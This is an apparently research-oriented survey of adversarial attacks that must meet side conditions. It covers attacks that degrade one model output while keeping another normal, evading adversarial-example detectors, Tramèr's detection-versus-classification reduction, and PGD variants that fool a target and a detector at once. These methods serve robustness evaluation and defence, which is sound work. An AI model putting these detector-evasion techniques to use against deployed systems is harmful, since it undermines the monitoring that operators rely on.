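# Adversarial Attacks with Side Conditions on Other Model Outputs

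## Adversarial attacks and side conditions

An adversarial attack alters an input to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is usually small, such as a slight shift in a photograph's colors or two swapped words in a sentence. In the simplest version, the attacker only needs to cause the wrong output while limiting the size of the change. Many attacks must also meet another requirement, such as keeping a second model from flagging the altered input or keeping the target model's other predictions accurate.

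In *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) degraded one output of a neural network while keeping the average error of another almost unchanged. The network takes photographs of urban streets from the Cityscapes benchmark. Its outputs include a label for each pixel, such as road or vehicle, and an estimate of disparity, the offset between two camera views, which is used to calculate depth. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. The labelling score, which measures the average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 54.20 to 17.08 out of 100, while the average disparity error went from 81.51 to 81.21. An ordinary attack on the labelling, with the same limit on pixel changes but no constraint on disparity error, raised that error to 119.67. Monitoring only the average disparity error would therefore have revealed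 the ordinary attack but not the selective one.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The target model is the model under attack, or the one task under attack within that model. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early examples to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently showed that gradient-based optimisation finds such inputs for neural networks.

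The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make, measured by a stated distance D. For images, the most common distance is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance measures the straight-line length of the whole change, so a few pixels can move a lot if the rest barely move. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the assumption behind the budget in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which is that small changes do not alter the true class of the input. A changed prediction is a mistake only if this assumption holds.

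An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder by roughly an order of magnitude, according to Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the answers, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the original. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but researchers use it to test the worst case, since a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less.

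*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard white-box attack for testing models. For an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original input plus a random change inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a tiny change would raise it.
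3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))), where y is the true label, L the loss and Π the projection.

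This climb may not reach the worst input within the budget, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

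Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, since a stronger attack could only lower it. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports more recent CIFAR-10 figures at a budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of four attacks. Mean robust accuracy across 98 models trained to resist attack is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, about 18 points below its 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. None of these figures involves a side condition.

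### The general problem

A side condition is a requirement the altered input must meet besides fooling the target model and staying within the budget. Suppose a function g turns the requirement into a number that is at most 0 when the input meets it and positive when it does not. For an input x with true label y and a target model f, an untargeted attack then has to find an x′ such that

- D(x, x′) ≤ ε (the change is within the budget),
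- f(x′) ≠ y (the target model is wrong),
- g(x′) ≤ 0 for every side condition g.

Very different requirements fit this form. In the street-scene case, g is the depth loss on the altered image minus the depth loss on the original, so the condition holds when depth estimation is no worse. For a detector, a model or test that flags inputs as probably tampered with, g is the suspicion score minus the threshold for flagging. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) requires a minimum similarity to the original for text classifiers, so g is the required similarity minus the measured one. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) expresses rules about data in the same way, such as a limit on the ratio of debt to income in a credit application. In the first two examples, g depends on an auxiliary output, meaning any output other than the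 one under attack, from the same model or another.

The perturbation budget is formally a condition too, but it is easy to enforce because its shape is simple and clipping restores it after every step. The set of inputs that satisfy a condition on a neural network's output has no such simple shape, and no quick operation moves an input back into it. As Bryniarski and colleagues point out, ordinary PGD handles one requirement of this kind, that the model give the wrong answer, by making it the objective to maximise. PGD has no similar way to handle a second.

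Conditions can be hard or soft. An altered input fails a hard condition even if g(x′) is only slightly above 0. Violating a soft condition counts against the attack, but enough damage to the target model can make up for it. Many attacks are defined with a hard condition but use a soft one in the search. Guo and colleagues, for example, require that no other task's loss rise, but replace this rule with a weighted sum of losses during the search. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that such penalty methods may return an input that violates the original condition. The remedy is to check the hard condition again at the end. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) makes this easy by giving each rule a penalty that is at most 0 exactly when the rule holds, so the same function can be used in the search and the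 final check.

It also matters whether the side condition and the attack budget apply to each input or only on average. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the usual attack, which has the same limit for every input, with attacks that may change some inputs more than others. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) covers both with a single parameter p. When p is infinite, no input may move further than ε. When p is finite, only the expected p-th power of the distance must stay within ε to the power p, so an attacker can leave hard-to-attack inputs unchanged and move others further.

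Guo and colleagues define their side condition for each image, but their results are averages over the dataset, which cannot show whether each image met it. A mean disparity error of 81.21 could mean that the attack left depth intact on every image, or that it worsened depth on half the images and improved it on the other half.

The measure that can is the joint success rate: the share of inputs for which one altered version fools the target and meets every side condition. For n inputs it is

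(1/n) × the number of inputs i with D(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε, f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and g(x′ᵢ) ≤ 0 for every g.

Nishad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the input changes the classifier's answer without breaking a rule. Separate rates for the two requirements do not determine how often an attack meets both. If an attack fools the target on 80 of 100 images and meets the side condition on 70, the joint success rate could be anything from 50% to 70%. If it does each on 50 images, the joint rate could be zero. The same altered version of an image must also meet both requirements, since the attacker can submit only one version.

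When the defense includes a detector, the attack success rate also depends on the detector's threshold. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore fix the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, for example at 5%, and report the share of targeted attacks that succeed at that setting. A result of 94% might mean that 94% of the altered images fooled the classifier and the detector caught none, or that all of them fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%. The two outcomes are equally bad for the defender. Evaluations also need to state which inputs they count. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers, though not all, count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

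### Where a side condition comes from

The formula is the same whoever sets the condition. What a low joint success rate says about robustness is not.

Some side conditions come from the defence being tested. If a system rejects every input that its detector flags, an attack succeeds only if its image fools the classifier without setting off the detector. A low joint success rate is then evidence that the defence works, provided the attack was strong and the detector does not reject too many clean inputs.

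Attackers choose other conditions themselves. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives the usual reason for sparing other tasks, which is that it makes the attack harder to detect. The attacker may also need the input to stay usable. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The match must stay watchable, but the change doesn't have to be invisible, because the viewers want the attack to succeed and will put up with odd cropping.

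The attacker can drop a side condition that is only a preference, since nothing in the system enforces it. Any altered input that succeeds with the condition also succeeds without it. A low joint success rate therefore shows only that selective failures are hard to produce, not that the model is robust to ordinary attacks. A high rate is more informative, because it shows that the target can fail while the other outputs give no warning.

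The remaining source of side conditions is the evaluator, who sets them to decide whether an adversarial example is valid. Suppose an attack on a classifier of film reviews replaces "gripping" with "tedious" and the predicted sentiment flips from positive to negative. The new prediction is correct, so the attack hasn't exposed an error. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, build such requirements into the definition of an attack. They ask the designer to state which changes are available, what meaning or function must survive, whether the result looks plausible to a person, and whether it withstands routine preprocessing such as image compression. They define preserved meaning by a set of automated tests, since exact equivalence is in general undecidable, and they leave plausibility mostly to human judges.

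Evaluators therefore often use a proxy, a computed score that stands in for what they care about. The perturbation budget, for example, is a proxy for the true class being unchanged. Evaluators may count inputs on which the model made no mistake as failures if a proxy is too lenient, or miss real failures if it is too strict.

The same rule can be a defence in one setting and only a test of validity in another. Nishad and colleagues describe industrial plants where certain relations between sensor readings always hold in normal operation, and where the control system checks those relations as a separate layer of anomaly detection. If no software checked them and a researcher only discarded records that could not occur, the rule would not stop an attacker from submitting an impossible record.

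### Overstated threats and overstated defences

One worry is that experiments without side conditions exaggerate the danger. NIST cites two studies that applied attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, to security data and got infeasible examples. An experiment that didn't check feasibility could count every one of these as a success. Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attackers to small changes matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. That inference is sound when a real attacker has more freedom than the limit allows, but much weaker when the attacker must also satisfy a detector or keep a table of figures consistent, because each condition reduces that freedom.

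A weak attack also makes a condition look more protective than it is. One defence planted patterns in a classifier during training so that attacks would move towards them and a detector could recognise the attacks. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 2%. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the same defence on CIFAR-10 within the same budget, using a search that handled the classifier and the detector together more carefully, and succeeded on 100% of inputs with the false-alarm rate at 5%. NIST describes a history of such reversals. Like Carlini and colleagues, it calls for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

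Side conditions make this second problem worse. An altered input that fools the target and meets every condition proves that such inputs exist, and anyone can check it. A failed search may mean that no such input exists or that the search was poor, and each added condition makes a poor search more likely. A measured joint success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve.

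## Theory: what a side condition costs the attacker

With a perfect search and a fixed budget, adding a side condition can never raise an attack's success rate, because every altered input that succeeds with the condition also succeeds without it. The size of the change an attack needs is a finer measure than success rate. Let r be the size of the smallest change that fools the target, and s the size of the smallest change that fools it and meets the condition. Then s is at least r, and at a budget ε the condition protects only those inputs for which r ≤ ε < s. The same condition can therefore block most attacks at a small budget and none at a large one.

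Imperfect searches can appear to break this rule. In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) attacked a classifier that recognises glasses in photographs of faces. Its accuracy fell to 17.22% when the attack was also meant to protect a gender classifier, and to 10.17% when it was meant to protect an age classifier as well. The search optimised a sum of losses, which did not enforce either condition, and the two figures count only errors about glasses.

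### Two linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the gap between r and s has an exact formula. A linear classifier computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, and the sign of the score determines its answer. Suppose the attacker wants to flip one linear classifier, the target, while keeping another, the auxiliary, correct. Scale each score so that its weight vector, w₁ for the target and w₂ for the auxiliary, has length 1, and choose the signs so that a positive score means a correct answer on this input. The two scores m₁ and m₂ are then the margins, the straight-line distances from the input to each decision boundary. Let c be the cosine of the angle between w₁ and w₂.

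The attacker wants the shortest change δ, in ℓ2 distance, for which

- w₁·δ ≤ −m₁ (the target's score drops to zero or below),
- w₂·δ ≥ −m₂ (the auxiliary score does not drop below zero).

Here, a score of exactly zero on either classifier counts in the attacker's favour. If it did not, the attacker would need a slightly larger perturbation.

Without the second requirement, the smallest perturbation that fools the target classifier points directly opposite w₁ and has length m₁. It lowers the auxiliary score by c·m₁. If c·m₁ ≤ m₂, the auxiliary classifier is still correct, so the second requirement doesn't make the perturbation any larger. This is always the case when c is negative, because the perturbation then raises the auxiliary score.

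If c·m₁ is larger than m₂, the auxiliary score ends up c·m₁ − m₂ below zero, and the attacker has to bring it back without repairing the target. Moving at right angles to w₁ leaves the target's score alone. In the best such direction the auxiliary score rises by √(1 − c²) for each unit of distance, so the detour has length (c·m₁ − m₂)/√(1 − c²). Pushing further against w₁ than necessary would only lengthen both legs. By Pythagoras,

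s² = m₁² + (c·m₁ − m₂)²/(1 − c²) = (m₁² − 2c·m₁·m₂ + m₂²)/(1 − c²).

If m₁ = 1, m₂ = 0.2 and c = 0.8, the plain attack needs a change of length 1. That change would lower the auxiliary score by 0.8, which is 0.6 too much. Recovering the 0.6 takes a perpendicular change of length 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the total length is √2, or about 1.41. With a budget of 1.2, the plain attack is possible but the constrained one is not.

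The minimum perturbation size s depends heavily on the angle between the two weight vectors. With the same margins, s is 1.06 at a cosine of 0.5, 2.60 at 0.95 and 5.69 at 0.99. If the auxiliary classifier is initially correct, even by a small margin, s cannot exceed m₁/√(1 − c²), which is 1.67 at a cosine of 0.8. This bound grows without limit as c approaches 1. At c = 1 the boundaries are parallel, and no perturbation works if the auxiliary boundary is nearer.

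How much the condition adds to the size of the attack also depends on the choice of distance. Suppose the input has two features, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The plain attack lowers the first feature by 1, and the constrained attack also raises the second by 1. In ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the condition doubles the size of the attack from 1 to 2. In ℓ2 it adds 41%. In ℓ∞, which counts only the largest single change, it adds nothing, because the second feature can change by 1 without increasing the maximum. This is possible only because the target gives the second feature no weight. If the target gives weight to every feature, the smallest ℓ∞ attack already changes all of them by the full amount, so meeting a condition that this attack violates requires a larger one.

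For small enough changes to the input, a neural network's scores are almost linear, so the formula gives a first estimate when the gradients of the two outputs replace w₁ and w₂. Over larger distances, the curvature of the network's boundary can let a smaller change succeed, or make the change that the gradients suggest fail.

### Many linear classifiers at once

Belavadi and colleagues set out the same problem for any number of linear classifiers, some to attack and some to protect. Each feature i carries a price aᵢ for changing it, and the attacker may be barred from touching certain features. For ℓ1 distance the problem is

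- minimise t₁ + t₂ + …, subject to
- −tᵢ ≤ aᵢδᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every feature i that the attacker may change,
- yₖ(wₖ·(x + δ) + bₖ) ≤ 0 for every classifier k to attack,
- yₖ(wₖ·(x + δ) + bₖ) > 0 for every classifier k to protect.

Here yₖ is the correct answer for classifier k, written as +1 or −1, and bₖ is the classifier's constant. The absolute sizes of the changes are not linear, so the helper variables tᵢ replace them. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The ℓ∞ version uses a single t for all features and minimises it.

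Belavadi and colleagues take the Lagrangian dual of the ℓ2 version, which minimizes the squared length of the attack. Each requirement gets a nonnegative multiplier, which is the rate at which the squared length would shrink if the requirement were loosened. In the example with margins 1 and 0.2 and a cosine of 0.8, the multiplier on the auxiliary classifier is 10/3, so increasing that classifier's margin by 0.01 would shrink the squared length by about 0.033. A condition that doesn't lengthen the attack has a multiplier of zero.

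The program requires the protected classifiers to be correct, which is stricter than requiring their answers to stay the same. If the auxiliary classifier in the example started 0.2 on the wrong side of its boundary, the attacker would have to correct it, and the length of the perturbation would rise from 1.41 to 1.94. This requirement also explains why the protected classifier became slightly more accurate under attack in a small test on handwritten digits.

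If the weight vectors of linear classifiers are linearly independent, the attacker can produce any set of scores by changing the input. Adding conditions on more classifiers then requires a larger change, but never makes the attack impossible unless that change would push pixel values outside their permitted range. This exact solution does not carry over to neural networks, so the attacker has to search for a change that works.

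### A detector is worth at most a factor of two

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general result for one kind of condition, that a detector must not reject the altered input. The result concerns how much the best possible defence can gain from being allowed to reject inputs.

A classifier and its detector together form a system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Because x itself must get a correct label, a system that rejects everything is not robust. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of inputs on which the system is robust. It equals 100% minus a perfect attacker's joint success rate, if inputs that the system mislabels or rejects before any attack also count as successes.

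Tramèr proved that any such system yields an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that has at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows.

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that input.
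3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose the system is robust at distance ε on an input x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The new classifier could fail in only three ways, and each leads to a contradiction.

- The system accepts x̂ and labels it wrongly. But x̂ is within ε of x, where the system makes no such mistake.
- The system rejects x̂, and the search finds an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, so at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Again the system makes no such mistake there.
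- The search finds nothing. But x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts x.

Accuracy on unaltered inputs doesn't suffer either, because the classifier copies the system's label whenever there is one.

The argument closely resembles one in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver who gets 010 knows that there was an error. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips cannot turn one valid word into the other, but can correct only one by choosing the nearest valid word. In Tramèr's construction, clean inputs correspond to valid words, and searching for a nearby accepted input corresponds to decoding.

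Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance ε. The detector rejects x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepts an x̂ within ε of x and labels it wrongly. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust at x, which contradicts the assumption. The detector does reject some clean inputs, and its accuracy on unaltered data is only guaranteed to match the classifier's robust accuracy.

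Together the two theorems show that detection at distance ε and classification at distance ε/2 are equally hard, given unlimited computing time. They do not limit how much robustness a particular detector can add to a particular classifier. In the linear example, suppose the auxiliary classifier acts as a detector that rejects inputs when its score drops below zero. At a cosine of 0.99, it raises the attacker's distance from 1 to 5.69. The reduction converts this pair into a slow classifier that is correct on the same input up to a distance of about 2.84, much farther than the original target. At a cosine of 0.8, the guaranteed distance is only 0.71, less than the original target's 1. The reduction guarantees a more robust classifier only when the detector more than doubles the attacker's distance.

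Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors at twice the distance. For example, Tsipras and others proved that, on certain tasks, high accuracy on clean data forces low robust accuracy, and Schmidt and others showed that robust learning can need far more training data. Tramèr notes that results about computational hardness do not carry over, because a slow classifier does not contradict them.

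### Checking published detectors

The reduction can be used to check whether a reported detector is plausible, by halving the distance and comparing the resulting classifier's robust accuracy with that of the best known classifier. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. When the original paper gave only the shares of clean inputs wrongly rejected and adversarial inputs wrongly accepted, Tramèr subtracted both, along with the ordinary error rate, from 100%. One detector for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 5%, wrongly rejected 20% of clean inputs and missed 19% of attacks, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This method can underestimate robust accuracy because it may count the same input twice.

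For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier better than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly achieved 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 30%. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most but not all. The narrowest gaps between the implied classifier and the best known one were 7% against 5%, 98% against 94%, and 43% against 36%.

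The reduction alone can't be used to distinguish a false claim from a breakthrough, but none of the 12 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, and most had not tried adaptive attacks. One detector's designers reported at least 74% on the handwritten digits of MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. This is not credible, because 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can submit a genuine image of a different digit. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

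Classifiers have improved since 2022. Bunzel lists the current records on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024. The records include robust accuracies of 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 87.28% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 62.12% for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Few of these budgets match the ones Tramèr needed, but the records still give bounds, because a model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. For example, no CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard can exceed 75.28% at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255.

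Lower bounds for ℓ2 come from certified classifiers, which have a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the budget changes the answer. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports results for randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input. The best CIFAR-10 results are 34.1% at a distance of 1.25, 29.0% at 1.5 and 20.6% at 2.0.

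| Benchmark and distance | Reported for the detector | Implied classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Best classifier now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 90% at 1.7 | 90% at 0.85 | 66% | at most 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 75% at 2.9 | 75% at 1.45 | 30% | between 29.0% and 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 56% at 4.0 | 56% at 2.0 | 10% | between 20.6% and 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | at most 75.28% |
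| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80% at 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | at most 75.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 76% at 10/255 | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | at most 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 68% at 2/255 | 68% at 1/255 | 55% | at least 62.12% |

In four of these seven rows, the implied classifier still beats every model on the leaderboard. The 75% claim very probably does too, although the bounds alone don't prove it. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) raised the best result without external data at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from 80.42% to 84.86%, and the record has since reached 87.28%. That is a total gain of about 7 points, whereas the claim would need a gain of 45 points at a budget of 1.45. In the last row, however, the record holder may well reach 68% at 1/255, since it scores 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images.

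Tramèr's baseline was also too low for at least one distance. It came from attacking a single network at every distance, and that network kept 10% accuracy under attack at 2.0. Smoothing methods from 2019 and 2020 certify more than 18% at that distance. The detector's 56% is still far higher, but the gap is smaller than in the original comparison.

The current records are upper limits on true robust accuracy. All three come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a step applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. The step also hides some of the gradient that attacks rely on, and an adaptive attack lowered the accuracy slightly. If the true values are lower than the records, the detectors' claims look even less likely.

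Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling well below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the earlier 73.71% record, reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked images that the network got wrong. Evidently, some changes within the usual budget destroy the content of such small images, and no classifier can be expected to recover it. This is a reason for caution about a claim that implies 80% at 13/255.

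Certified classifiers and detectors had similar accuracy when the detector's budget was twice the classifier's. On CIFAR-10, a classifier from 2020 had 39% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a detector from 2021 had 37% at 8/255. At double those budgets the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr gives this agreement limited weight, because a gap would not have been surprising. Unlimited computing time helps certification, since one could check every point within the budget. Certified classifiers have also improved since then. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.78% at 8/255, which is higher than the older detector's result at the same budget, with no option to reject. By the converse theorem, it also implies a slow detector with 41.78% at 16/255, about ten points above the older detector's 32%.

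### Where the reduction does not apply

The slow classifier has to search a whole region around each rejected input for a point that a neural network accepts, and no known method does this reliably. The check on published detectors therefore assumes that unlimited computing time alone would not make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr believed this for two reasons. First, robustness on one artificial task provably requires more data, however much computation is available. Second, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that the failures on new images come from a shortage of data.

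Later evidence is mixed. The scaling study that set the 73.71% record found that more training computation improves robustness, up to a limit, but the reduction uses its extra computation at inference. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others of defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attack, none improved on a fixed model. The 2025 paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that extra computation at inference can help in principle, but the proof uses a specially built task in which a question has many valid answers, so it doesn't carry over to classification. Tramèr's assumption is unproven but still looks reasonable for image classifiers.

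Gluch and colleagues study a related problem in which all parties have limited computation. The attacker may send any inputs, with no distance budget. The attack succeeds if the defender gets many of them wrong and flags them about as often as it flags natural inputs. Meeting both requirements at once is difficult, though each is easy alone. Natural inputs pass unflagged, and inputs unlike anything in the training data are often hard to label.

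They prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either a single attack of computational size about S that beats every defender smaller than about √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker smaller than about √S, or both. The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of its inputs while changing the flag rate by at most 2 percentage points. The defence either keeps errors to at most 54% or shows a difference in flag rates of at least 0.1 percentage points. They point out that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply here, because there is no distance to halve and a difference in flag rates need not identify any particular input as altered.

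The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, so the distance must be a metric. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as an exception. A patch attack may change the pixels in one connected block by any amount, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image do not combine into one small patch. Some similarity scores for text have the same problem. If distance is 1 minus the cosine between two vectors, two 45-degree steps have a distance of 0.29 each, but the full 90 degrees has a distance of 1. Using the angle itself as the distance satisfies the triangle inequality.

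The converse also requires a point halfway between the original and the altered input. Tramèr states the theorem for any metric, but not every metric has such points. Suppose distance is the number of swapped words and ε is 1. No other text lies within half a word of the original, so robustness at distance 1/2 requires only accuracy, and the detector built from such a classifier never rejects anything. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by assuming that the set of allowed changes can be divided into equal smaller steps.

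Their work also shows that a defender can beat the factor of two if it sees the test inputs, including altered ones, before choosing a model. In that setting, the option to reject triples the distance the defence can tolerate in their analysis. The guarantee holds only if the learning procedure finds a suitable model, which it may not. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their practical version reached 73.9% with rejection. The best ordinary classifier now reaches 75.28% at the same budget without seeing the test inputs or rejecting any.

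The last restriction matters most for side conditions in general. The reduction covers only conditions that a system enforces by rejecting inputs, whether the check is a trained detector, a second model that has to agree or a rule about the data. It does not cover the condition in the street-scene attack by Guo and colleagues, where the depth error had to stay as low as on the original photograph. A defender who receives only the altered photograph has neither the original nor the true depths, so cannot measure that error or reject inputs because of it. The reduction sets no limit on how much harder such a condition makes the attack. That depends on how the two outputs respond to the same pixels, as in the linear case.

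## Optimisation: how an attack is computed under a side condition

Against neural networks, the attacker has to search for a change to the input, usually with some variant of PGD. In the simplest case, the change must make one classifier, the target, give a wrong answer while a second classifier keeps its answer. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (Khan, Yi and colleagues, 2020) defines such an attack as the smallest change that makes every classifier in a set give a label chosen in advance. For a classifier whose answer should not change, that label is the correct one.

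Two numbers describe how close an altered input x′ is to success:

- h(x′) is the target's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The target is wrong when h is negative.
- g(x′) is the second classifier's highest score for any other class minus its score for the class it originally chose. Its answer is unchanged when g is negative.

The attack needs both numbers to be negative at the same input, within the budget.

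### Why maximising the error is not enough

Early attacks on neural networks looked for the smallest change that caused an error. PGD instead maximises the model's loss while keeping the change within a fixed budget. This budget is the only constraint, and clipping can enforce it.

Bryniarski and colleagues explain that this exchange can handle only one requirement on a network's output. If the attacker minimises h, the requirement on g remains, and vice versa.

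Limits on the change itself are much easier to enforce, even when there are several. The attack in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) sets a separate limit for each pixel value and another for the total change. After every step it clips each value to its own limit, keeps the image within the valid range, and projects the change onto the set with a small enough total. The projection only shrinks changes towards zero, so it cannot undo the other two operations. An equally exact projection for the condition on g would require finding the nearest input on which the second classifier's prediction is unchanged, which is as hard as finding a smallest attack.

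### The weighted sum

The usual solution is to minimise h(x′) + λ·g(x′) within the budget, where λ is the penalty weight. A larger λ makes the second classifier's answer count for more. Khan and colleagues used an equally weighted sum of the squared differences between each classifier's output probabilities and its target label.

A sum can be low even though one of its parts is too high. Suppose the search can reach three altered inputs.

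| Altered input | h | g | h + g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | −5 | −4.9 | target still correct |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | attack succeeds |
| C | −5 | +0.1 | −4.9 | second classifier's answer changed |

Only B meets both requirements, but with equal weights it has the worst total. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its budget on a condition already met while another is unmet. At A, the second classifier's answer is far safer than it needs to be, and giving up a little of that safety would have been enough to mislead the target.

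No value of the weight λ gives B the lowest total, because B has a lower total than A only if λ is below about 0.04, and a lower total than C only if λ is above 24.5. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude across inputs and models. Attackers therefore often repeat the whole search with many weights. Even that may fail, since a weight that suits the end of a search may be wrong at its start.

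One partial remedy is to replace every negative value with zero before adding. A and C then have positive totals and B has a total of zero, whatever the weight. But a condition then contributes no gradient once it holds, so the next step can easily break it.

### Switching and projection

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two changes to PGD that don't use a weight. The simpler one lowers h when the target is still correct and g when it is already wrong. This way, the attack takes no steps to make an already wrong target more wrong while the condition on the second classifier is unmet. Each step uses only one gradient, so it doesn't matter if one gradient is much larger than the other.

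Switching works poorly when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step undoes much of the previous one. Suppose that at the current input h has gradient a = (2, 0) and g has gradient b = (−1, 1). A step of −0.1a lowers h by 0.4 but raises g by 0.2. A step of −0.1b then lowers g by 0.2 and raises h by 0.2. After both steps, h has fallen by 0.2 and g is unchanged.

Projection gets the same result in one step. It removes from a the part that lies along b:

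a − (a·b / b·b)·b = (2, 0) − (−2/2)·(−1, 1) = (1, 1).

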